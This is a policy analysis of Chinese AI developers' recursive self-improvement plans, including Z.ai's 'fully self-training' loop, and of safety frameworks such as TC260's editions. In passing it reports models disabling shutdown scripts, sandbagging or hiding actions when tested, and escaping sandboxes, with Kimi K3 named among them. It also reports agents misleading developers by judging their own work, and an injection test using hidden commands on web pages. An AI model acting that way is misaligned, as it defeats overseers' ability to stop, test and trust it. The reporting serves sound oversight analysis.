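In another experiment, agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. MiniMax's agent rewrote its instructions most actively, while agents that started with strict safety instructions tended not to change them. The researchers then gave four models the instructions that MiniMax's agent had rewritten, and attacked each with 30 web pages containing hidden or deceptive commands. Successful attacks on DeepSeek's V3.2 fell from seven to four, and on a small Qwen model from 16 to ten. Liu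 and colleagues attributed the improvement to the many posts about security on Moltbook, so an agent that read a different forum might have rewritten its instructions for the worse.

These agents changed their notes, tools and instructions but did not train models, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about successor training. They still show that a Chinese state-backed laboratory has looked for harm from AI that modifies itself and published unflattering results about Chinese products.

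### How American frameworks treat automated AI research

American developers name automated AI research as a separate danger more often than Chinese developers do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose policies address autonomous AI improvement. Google DeepMind's policy covers the misuse of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". Such misuse could lead to other powerful models being built unsafely or spreading.

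Some of these policies set thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks self-improvement alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its higher threshold for self-improvement is a model that can fully automate AI research. If a model reached that threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had adequate safeguards. The threshold measures what a model can do, which the Shanghai laboratory's tests of deception did not. The framework is looser than the scientists' red line because it permits the research once the safeguards are in place.

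American developers' policies have gaps too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies on 65 criteria, faults xAI for leaving automated AI research out of its list of risks. xAI plans to monitor how much of its code its models write, but the graders did not think that was enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) found that policies also differ in how often companies test and in how they respond to a dangerous model. Some companies would delete the model's parameters, while others would only pause development.

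A threshold in a voluntary policy binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can change it. It still gives outsiders something specific to hold the company to, which they lack with DeepSeek because it has never set a threshold.

### Z.ai's framework for open-weight models

Z.ai came closest to having a framework of its own in November 2026. Three of its employees and five people from Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a companion to the Shanghai document. The framework argues that open-weight models need a wider margin of safety than closed ones, so a capability that would be tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot monitor its use, restore safeguards that users have removed, or withdraw it.

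They adapt the Shanghai framework's three zones to the release of model weights. A developer can release a green model in full but should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its release.

The paper leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it worse. It keeps the Shanghai framework's red lines on loss of control as grounds for suspending a release, but a suspension would not prevent Z.ai from using the model in-house to train the next one. After a release, any organization with enough computing power could have the model train a successor, and any internal approval rule Z.ai followed would not apply.

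The document also mostly makes recommendations to developers in general, and Z.ai does not say in it that it will follow all of them. It is therefore doubtful that the document fulfills the Seoul commitments, which the company signed two and a half years earlier.

Z.ai's conduct is more encouraging. In August 2026 it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more users gained access through Z.ai's own service, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay hurt Z.ai by giving competitors time to catch up, though less than forgoing the release would have. Z.ai also staged this release three months before the framework that recommends doing so appeared.

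### Ratings by outsiders

In November, Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers' policies with the European Union's code of practice. It named frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. On this measure, the three Chinese companies were behind even xAI, whose framework the graders had judged inadequate.

A company might take safety precautions without publishing them. However, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account by visitors to the World AI Conference, says that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations and seldom as a research priority. Companies with that attitude are unlikely to forgo successor training on their own initiative, but they might well comply if the government told them to. The observation is therefore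 stronger evidence against self-restraint than against state restraint.

Tests of the models were also discouraging. A state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In May 2026, Concordia AI's own monitoring of frontier models, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. That summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a British test environment during security tests but caused no direct harm, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026).

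### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data

Moonshot AI signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the AIIA's, yet it offers one of the clearest examples of a Chinese developer giving up some of a model's capability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

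Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The new model was still more than twice as successful at hacking as its predecessor. Moonshot then published the weights of what became the leading open-weight model, so anyone could download it with its remaining hacking ability.

Removing training data is a stronger commitment than training a model to refuse. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defenses available for open-weight models, because users can often strip out refusals with a little extra training but would have to teach the model the missing knowledge. An attacker can still supply some of that knowledge in a prompt. The studies they cite found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, which makes the method attractive but also means Moonshot gave up less by using it. Its main loss was probably among security firms that use such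 models to find weaknesses in their clients' systems.

Scrutiny from abroad might also have given Moonshot a reason to weaken its model's hacking skills, to protect its foreign business. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that the hacking abilities of open models create a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training Kimi K3 on the outputs of a stronger model, in this case Anthropic's.

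Moonshot gave something up by removing the data, which is modest evidence that it would be willing to require human approval for successor training. Suppose, for illustration, that a willing developer would remove such data 40% of the time, and an unwilling one 20% of the time. The removal would then raise the chance that Moonshot was willing from 30% to about 46%. The increase may be smaller, because restricting what customers can do with a model is different from restricting how the company builds the next one.

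Moonshot could delete material on cyberattacks from its training data and still sell an excellent programming assistant. Deleting material on AI research would harm the product far more, because a model that trains its successor needs to write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and customers pay for those skills. A developer that wanted to forgo autonomous successor training would have to keep the skills and restrict how its own staff used them.

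## What Chinese companies and researchers say and do about AI that trains its successor

Among Chinese developers, Z.ai has spoken most openly about having AI train its successor. In 2024 its chief executive signed the scientists' red line against AI improving itself without approval. By September 2026 the company was raising billions of dollars, partly so that each GLM model could prepare the training of the next.

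### Z.ai's "fully self-training" model

Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, announced a two-year program in a letter to staff in July 2026, which Ke (2026) summarized in *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布*. Tang expects high-quality human data to run out soon and wants to replace it with data that AI systems generate by competing against each other. Tang also wants to let a system rewrite its own code in a secure, isolated computing environment, so that human engineers no longer limit the pace of improvement.

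In the letter, Tang promised to invest on the order of 10 billion, presumably yuan, in safety through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its decisions. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on all its research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Ke's report on the company's results, *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026). At that rate, 10 billion would cover more than two years of research. Spending that much on interpretability would be much stronger evidence of a commitment to safety than promising to spend it. Tang probably also expected outsiders to read the letter, because the text in 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026) is addressed both to employees and to "partners" who care about AI's future.

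In September, Z.ai defined "fully self-training" in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The next GLM model would train in environments that the previous one had built, which the company called a recursive self-improvement loop. QbitAI's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* describes its three parts:

- **Data.** Models generate training data, partly by playing against each other. Fixed rules, test runs, other models and human spot checks filter out bad data.
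- **Environments.** Agents collect real-world tasks and attempt them. They also write the programs that check the answers and make sure that each task has a solution.
- **Infrastructure.** The model helps to improve the software that trains and runs it, and that will train its successor.

Z.ai raised about US$5 billion, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). Some Chinese reports said that 60% of the money, about US$3 billion, would go to recursive self-improvement (RSI), but that share also has to pay for the next base model and computing power. QbitAI's breakdown does not list interpretability separately. Z.ai had a reason to make the plan sound exciting, since it was selling the new shares at less than half the price investors had paid in July.

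Under the plan, people would do much less of the work of preparing a model's training. They would spot-check only a sample of the data, and agents would write many of the tests that determine whether an answer earns a reward. But the plan's three parts don't specify who chooses the new model's design, commits the computing power and accepts the result. Z.ai could carry out the whole plan and still have a person approve every training run, or it could hand those decisions to AI too.

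### A model that helped speed up its own servers

Z.ai published its first result a few days later. An agent running on GLM-5.3 had helped the company run a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips, for which much of the necessary software was immature or missing. ifanr's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) reports that in two weeks the system went from its first run on these chips to handling all the model's traffic, and its throughput (the work it processed in a given time) rose to 3.2 times the starting level.

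Lü (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*, credits the agent with most of this work, whereas ifanr reports that it analyzed bottlenecks, proposed solutions and made some of the code changes.

The engineers' main contribution was a better way for the agent to check its work. A full performance test took hours, and a result such as "throughput fell by 20%" did not reveal the cause. So the team gave the agent quick tests of individual parts of the system, which showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option worked best under which conditions. Phoenix's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) gives three examples of what followed:

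- Rounding errors had been building up as texts got longer. The fix is now part of Flash Linear Attention, an open-source project, so people can inspect it.
- One kind of data transfer had been waiting for other work to finish. Letting the two overlap cut its overhead from more than 30% to less than 1%.
- A routine had been calculating the same quantity four times. The agent restructured it and made it 1.71 times as fast.

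These results are believable because speed and correctness are easy to measure. The improvements made the model cheaper to run but not more intelligent. They could still help train a successor, since modern training requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers. According to Tang, each task an agent completes, together with the tests that check it, can also become training material for the next model.

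Tang wrote that Z.ai was still far from RSI but that "the smallest loop" already existed. People still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed every high-risk change. This supervised automation would probably satisfy the scientists' red line. The protection from review depends on who decides which changes are high-risk, because an agent that made that decision could avoid review by calling its own changes routine.

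*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang described RSI as a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight. Amodei likewise warns about RSI while running a company that automates its own research. Tang's warning is some evidence that Chinese developers know about the danger, but Z.ai has not dropped any part of its plan in response.

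### Aims and figures from other Chinese developers

Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Luo told the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event in Beijing, that developers could already see an "implementable and actionable path" to it. The audience included major policymakers, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), and Luo evidently did not expect them to object.

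Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has described a similar aim. Zilan Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Wu thinks AI will eventually build its own training infrastructure, improve its data and upgrade its own architecture until its intelligence goes beyond what its training gave it. Wu expects this to happen as AI gains experience of the physical world, but Alibaba hasn't built such a system.

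In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of the new code committed to the company's shared software. This self-reported figure doesn't show who decided what to build, how carefully anyone checked the code, or how much faster the company develops models. For example, if writing code took up 40% of a project's time and AI made that part five times as fast, the project would still need 60% of its original time for everything else and 8% for code, so it would finish less than 1.5 times as fast.

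The video company Kuaishou has a system called AgentX in which agents help to propose changes, write the code and run A/B tests, which give different users the old and new versions and compare the results. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to recursive self-improvement, treats this as industrial experimentation. Users' behavior provides an outside check on the changes, which a model cannot provide by judging its own work.

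*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search apparently named after Beijing's Zhongguancun district, gives the most detailed account of what people still decide. Its developers rated AI's autonomy in separate research and development tasks on a five-step scale. At the middle step, AI handles routine work but a person must approve consequential decisions. One step higher, AI plans and carries out the work independently within goals and limits that people set. At the top step, it also chooses the research goals and coordinates the stages of development.

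No task reached the top step of the scale, and only one of the 99 individual ratings did. But some tasks reached the step below, which no longer requires a person to approve consequential decisions. A developer that automated one task after another to that step could end up with nobody approving those decisions, without ever having decided to end human approval.

### AI that designs neural networks

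Chinese researchers have also automated the search for new architectures, the arrangements of calculations inside neural networks. An AI system proposes a design, writes the code, trains a model with that design, and uses the result to choose the next one.

According to Qian, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new architectures in two days. The institute's software also recorded how agents used tools in real tasks and fed those records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop".

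*ASI-Evolve* (2026) may continue the same work, since its numbers are so similar. Over 1,773 rounds, the system generated 1,350 candidate architectures, and 105 of them outperformed the human-designed DeltaNet. The best scored 0.97 points higher, nearly three times the gain from recent human improvements. The researchers also used the system to prepare training data and develop learning algorithms, and they described the combined process as a closed loop for AI self-improvement.

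People built the search system and chose the design it had to beat. The AI then did much of what a researcher in this field does. A better architecture is a step toward a better model, but someone must still decide to use it in a large training run. A gain in small models may also shrink or disappear in a large one, a problem Anthropic had with its April 2026 experiment.

### Comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI

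American companies have published similarly incomplete figures. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool Claude Code, and that code output per person had risen to eight times its earlier level. MiniMax had claimed the same 80% four months earlier, but this does not show that it was ahead, because the companies may count code differently and the percentage does not measure how difficult or useful the code is.

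By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research department had 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every human workday, according to ifanr's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026). OpenAI's measure counts how long agents run, so a day spent on a bad idea raises it as much as a day that produces a discovery.

OpenAI also tests how well its models do AI research, including finding faults in research systems, improving training methods and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on this "RSI Index" and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. Huxiu points out that OpenAI has not published all the tasks or the formula for combining their scores. A score of 57.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model can do 57.9% of the work, or that OpenAI is 57.9% of the way to RSI.

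An Anthropic experiment came closer to having AI train another model than Z.ai's work on its servers did. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the safety of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 methods and settled on one that needed only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model came close to the released version of Opus 4.8 on the chosen safety tests. Sonnet did not create Opus or choose its architecture, but it changed the model's parameters, while Z.ai's agent changed the software around a model.

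On this evidence, the leading American companies have automated at least as much of their research as Chinese companies have, and they disclose more about it. A Chinese company that copied current American practice would be no less careful than the American companies are.

### The five levels in "The Last AI Built by Humans"

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a plan for AI that could take over its own improvement. They included people from ByteDance, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that the paper is partly a response to the rising cost of building models.

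The paper divides RSI into five levels by how much of the improvement process AI controls. This table follows the summary in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and ifanr's account. For the first four levels, the last column is inferred from what AI takes over at the next level.

| Level | What AI does | Main decisions left to people |
|---|---|---|
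| 1 | Carries out improvements that people designed | What to improve and how |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them | What the model should learn from |
| 3 | Decides what experience it needs next | How the model changes once it is in use |
| 4 | Turns feedback from use into lasting changes | How the improvement process works |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process and passes it on to its successors | Goals, protected tests, access to resources, and whether to release a model |

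The authors sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. About 370 were at Levels 1 and 2, and only about 29 were at Level 5. The levels are based on what the AI was allowed to change, so a Level 5 system might improve very little. Sustained improvement from one generation of models to the next remains unsolved.

Even at Level 5, the plan allows people to set goals, keep tests out of the AI's reach, control its resources and veto a release. That is reassuring, but weaker than the scientists' red line, because the plan does not require these controls. A veto on release also comes after training, so it would not stop an AI system from training its successor unsupervised. If people also had to approve the computing power for each run, they could stop the training before it began. In the most ambitious version that ifanr describes, AI would propose its own goals and revise the tests, which would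 remove two of the controls.

The Rundown AI observes that these researchers present RSI as a milestone, while the leading American companies also treat it as a danger. One warning sign in OpenAI's safety policy is that models keep improving, generation after generation, five times as fast as in 2024, so that a year's progress at the 2024 rate would take about ten weeks. Anthropic's threshold is AI that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that sharply accelerated development, though the company admits that the threshold has been hard to apply. Google DeepMind's threshold is the full automation of a team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

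These thresholds measure the speed and cost of automated research, whereas the Chinese levels describe who controls it. A Level 2 system might therefore be fast enough to cross OpenAI's thresholds while a Level 5 system might be too slow. The Chinese scale is more useful for a rule requiring human approval, because it separates the decisions people could keep from those they could hand over.

The paper shows that researchers at ByteDance, one of the seven main developers, and at other major Chinese institutions want to build such systems. It doesn't commit ByteDance itself to building them.

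### Better products are not proof of recursion

A system can produce a better model, or a faster server, without getting any better at producing improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies whose authors described their own systems as RSI. They distinguished evidence about the final product from evidence about the process that made it, and listed five claims that need different tests. Z.ai's server project can serve as an example for each:

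| Claim | What would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The product improved | The final system beats the original on tasks that played no part in its development | The servers are faster under new kinds of traffic |
| Gains accumulate | Tests after each round show steady progress | Each week's version is faster than the last |
| The process is repeatable | Independent reruns from the same start also produce gains | A second agent, starting again, also speeds up the servers |
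| The improver got better | A later improver achieves more than an earlier one from the same start, with the same resources | GLM-6.0 speeds up the original servers more than GLM-5.3 did |
| Improvement compounds | Repeated comparisons of this kind show growing gains | GLM-7.0 adds more to that ability than GLM-6.0 did |

Ninety percent of the studies had some evidence that the product improved beyond the tasks used in development, but only 60% tested it on tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes. 22% tested two or more reruns of the whole process. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 included some related comparison, but only four ran what Chen and colleagues call a swap test, which compares an earlier and a later improver from the same start with the same resources.

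Choosing the best of many attempts can also make chance look like progress. If 1,350 new architectures were all as good as an old one, and random error in each test had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest-scoring one would on average beat the old design by about one point through luck alone. Retesting it on new tasks would remove most of this false gain.

A system that judges its own work can mislead its developers as well. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model increasingly approved of its own answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task it was meant to learn. Z.ai's plan to have agents write the tests for their own training tasks carries this risk, which is one reason its human spot checks matter.

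Huxiu reached a similar conclusion to Chen and colleagues. It described a system called AIDE² that ran for eight days without supervision and produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it had not seen. Nobody had shown that the improved system was better at making the next improvement. Huxiu recommended that people keep a final veto and hidden tests, and that the system not control its own evaluator or permissions.

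This evidence weakens the claim that Chinese developers are already achieving recursive self-improvement, and the same claim about American developers. It is less relevant to whether Chinese developers would accept a requirement for human approval of successor training, because an AI could train a successor unsupervised without recursion.

### Whether China expects a different path to AGI

Qian writes in the newsletter ChinaTalk that many Chinese scientists expect AI to improve itself through contact with the physical world, while leading American companies expect this to happen mainly through code. Before the autumn of 2026, many observers, including Astral Codex Ten, took the simpler view that Chinese developers had little interest in recursive self-improvement.

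Zhang Peng described such a process in an interview before Z.ai went public. Developers first build a "brain" that understands language and images, then give it hands and feet so that it can act and learn from what happens. Others emphasize different parts of it. ByteDance has worked on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Andrew Yao considers embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical bodies) crucial for understanding the physical world. Zhang Bo, an AI pioneer at Tsinghua, expects AI to learn first from people, then from virtual environments and finally from the physical world.

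Qian thinks China's circumstances encourage this view. China has many factories and robots but limited access to advanced chips, so its researchers have reason to favor a theory in which computing power matters less. State funding also goes to practical uses of AI, and scientists who want AGI can present work on robots or agents as a contribution to the economy. The latest Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, which Qian takes as a sign that these scientists are gaining influence.

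Autonomous successor training would be slow and distant in China if developers needed robots to complete the loop, because robots wear out and physical experiments take longer than running a program. But Qian also warns against relying on the terms Chinese developers use for their work. The Shanghai Innovation Institute didn't mention RSI when it announced its closed loop, and neither did MiniMax when it announced its 80% figure. Any software company gains from automating coding, whatever it believes about AGI, so Chinese laboratories could move toward RSI without adopting the American theory behind it.

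The events of September support this warning, but part of the argument now looks dated because Chinese developers no longer avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Z.ai used it in English in a stock exchange notice, and 35 researchers put RSI in the subtitle of their paper. Raising money may have given Z.ai a reason to use the term, just as state funding had given others a reason to talk about practical benefits.

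The emphasis on robots also looks weaker. None of the three parts of Z.ai's loop requires a robot. *The Last AI Built by Humans* presents coding as the clearest route to RSI, because a program can be tested at once, while experiments in robotics, science and medicine are slower and more expensive. On this point the paper is close to Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, Z.ai and this paper do not represent all of Chinese AI, and many laboratories may continue to put robots first.

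Some Chinese commentators remain unimpressed by talk of recursive self-improvement (RSI), whether it comes from China or abroad. In September, ifanr called the American argument over the dangers of RSI a struggle for computing power, capital and profit. Commentators who see safety warnings as marketing are unlikely to urge Chinese companies to hold back because of them.

### Whether any Chinese developer has ruled it out

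No Chinese developer appears to have publicly ruled out autonomous successor training. There is much more evidence about Z.ai than about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, ByteDance or Tencent, so one of them may have an undisclosed internal rule. Z.ai's review of high-risk changes comes closest to a restriction, but Tang presented it as current practice and did not promise to continue it as the models improve.

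Z.ai has not said that it will train a successor without human approval either. The company could keep "fully self-training" within the red line by promising that a named person will approve each training run and that its staff will take part in the decisive steps. This would require little change at present, since its engineers already set the goals and build the tests. The longer Z.ai publishes detailed plans for self-training without such a promise, the more likely it is that the company wants to keep the option of training a successor without human approval.

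That is evidence for the premise that the rival is less careful, at least for the claim that Chinese developers would not restrain themselves. The evidence is limited because Z.ai cannot yet build a system that does the whole job, and its American competitors are automating the same work. Only a state rule would bind all Chinese developers at once.

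## The regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework and the rules around it

No binding Chinese rule appears to require a person's approval before an AI system trains another. State bodies have warned about loss of control in all three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, and the latest, from September 2026, mentions recursive self-improvement. But the framework is only advice. China's binding rules on AI mostly apply once a company offers a product to the public, which may happen months after training, or never if the company uses the model only internally.

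The standards committee TC260 publishes the framework each September, during China's national cybersecurity week, under the guidance of the CAC. The official notice lists research institutes and companies among the drafters of the third edition (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second edition. Some of the companies that a rule on training would bind therefore help write the advice that could lead to such a rule.

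### From a future risk to a current trend

The first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists uncontrollable AI last among three ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It describes the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. The official English translation states that "there is a risk" of this, but the Chinese original states only that it could not be ruled out, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

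A table at the end of the 2024 document matches risks with technical countermeasures. The only countermeasure it lists for uncontrollable AI is emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety or health. A laboratory training a new model doesn't clearly fall into any of these areas. The document also doesn't mention AI that improves itself. It uses the word "recursively" once, in advice on tracing responsibility when one AI product relies on another.

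The second edition, from September 2025, describes a more specific scenario in which AI's intelligence makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap", and only after that does AI acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, cited by The Straits Times, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose".

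The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), no longer treats self-improvement as hypothetical. Its preface describes a self-accelerating trend in which models learn, optimize themselves, and improve recursively. TC260 calls for close attention to whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. Thorbecke's English summary in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says the framework warns that AI "may show" such a trend, but the Chinese text states that AI *has already shown* it.

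TC260's remark covers more than autonomous successor training and would apply equally to Z.ai's supervised work on its servers. In the preface, TC260 asks only for attention and vigilance, which a company can give without changing how it trains its models.

Elsewhere in the third edition, TC260 describes recent misbehavior by AI models:

- Some models refused to shut down, and altered or disabled the script that would have stopped them.
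- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done.
- Some broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 concluded that such behavior makes it harder to interrupt models and to trust the results of safety tests. Both problems would weaken a rule requiring human approval. A manager who approves a training run based on a test that the model has manipulated does not really control that run.

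The third edition also covers AI-generated training data (synthetic data). If developers repeatedly mix it into training without proper checks, a model can forget rare information and accumulate errors. This risk applies directly to Z.ai's plan to have each model prepare data for the next, but TC260 treats it as a quality problem. A developer could solve it with better filters, without having a person approve the training.

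### What TC260 tells developers to do

| Edition | Loss-of-control scenario | Main advice to developers on control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | AI might copy itself and compete with people for control | Hold ethics reviews, test regularly, and be able to restore earlier versions |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first | Keep people in control at critical stages, and install emergency stops |
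| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, which may outrun human control | Build safety into every stage, from design to retirement |

The 2024 edition has ten guidelines for developers. They include securing the training environment, finding "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" (methods for making a model follow human values), and testing models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). None requires a person to approve training. TC260 wrote that AI should "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control", but it addressed this to users in key areas, such as government departments, and gave developers no matching instruction.

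TC260 also proposed in 2024 that the authorities register AI systems above a certain threshold of "computing and reasoning capacities" and require safeguards throughout their life cycle, including research and development. The state would at least learn from registration which companies had systems powerful enough to train a successor, but registration would not give anyone a veto over the training.

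The second edition is more practical than the first. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures arranged by stage of development and use. One is the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version during research. Sheehan and Singer quote another, which provides for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

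An emergency stop is a weaker control than an approval requirement. Approval is needed before a training run starts, whereas an emergency stop is used only after people notice that the run is going wrong. If the new model seems to be improving normally, nobody has a reason to stop the run.

An appendix to the framework's second edition comes closest to the scientists' red line. Under the appendix's first principle for trustworthy AI, developers should establish human control at "critical stages" so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". A regulator could reasonably treat the start of a large training run as a critical stage, in which case the principle would resemble the Beijing red line without its requirement of human assistance.

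The third edition keeps an appendix on trustworthy AI and adds a nine-page one on managing the risks of agents. Companies should build safety requirements into every step of design, development, launch, operation and retirement, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped draft the edition, told state television that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks.

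TC260 now also wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Xi Jinping had already listed almost the same measures in a July speech that MIRI quotes, so the passage mainly shows that Xi's position has reached the technical bureaucracy.

Two features of the third edition make a strict limit on training less likely. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), though the same sentence gives development and safety equal weight. It also recommends grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A model that a company uses only to build the next one has no public application and few users, so it might receive a low grade on every measure except intelligence.

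### Which rules are binding

Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the third edition is a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. A company could ignore it without breaking the law, but might have more difficulty with officials later.

The rules and plans around the framework differ in how binding they are and in what they cover:

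| Document | Status | What it covers | Bearing on successor training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Recommended | All stages of AI development and use | Calls for human control in general terms |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Recommended | Agents that act for users | Users keep the final decision |
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Services for the Chinese public | Exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public |
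| Science ethics review measures, 2023 | Binding | Research that raises ethical risks | A committee may have to approve the project |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Binding | Cybersecurity, with general provisions on AI | No approval requirement for training |
| Export controls, October 2026 | Planned | Transfers of AI technology abroad | Do not cover training inside China |
| General AI law | Planned | Not yet settled | Could include an approval rule |

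The CAC and other government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. The Straits Times reports that developers must become better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the dangers. Users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The translator Cowhig (2026) gives the document's title as "Opinions", a type of policy document that sets out what the government wants from officials and companies but usually carries no penalties of its own.

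When a laboratory has its own agent train a model, the laboratory is both developer and user. If the guidelines apply to such internal work, someone on its staff should be able to overrule the agent. That would not necessarily require anyone to approve the agent's decisions, since a manager who could cancel a training run at any time but never looked at one would arguably still have the final say. A stricter reading would require a person to confirm each important decision, which would make the guidelines close to an approval rule.

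**Ethics review** is the only binding procedure on the list that can apply before research begins. Measures from the Ministry of Science and Technology and other bodies, which took effect in December 2023, require institutions that do ethically sensitive AI work to set up review committees. Outside experts must also conduct a second review of some projects, including models able to mobilize public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for uses that involve safety or health risks.

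A general-purpose chatbot model could plausibly fall into the first group and so need both reviews. But the committee belongs to the institution doing the research, and it approves a project as a whole. Once it approved a two-year program of "self-training", the AI system might train several generations of models without another vote. The measures were also not written for successor training, so a committee could approve such a program after considering only privacy, bias and political content.

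Modest changes could still turn ethics review into a rule requiring human approval. The ministry would need to add autonomous successor training to the list of projects that require outside experts, and require a new review for each generation. TC260 has recommended better standards for ethics review since 2024, so the change would fit existing policy.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, covers AI safety for the first time, according to *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives* (Li, 2026). Its article on AI commits the state to ethical norms, risk monitoring and supervision, but doesn't require developers to seek permission for training. A broader AI law is still under study. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up that research, but this is still some way from drafting a law. Geopolitechs observed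 in 2025 that the CAC had become cautious after its rules on generative AI and was using TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence without new binding laws.

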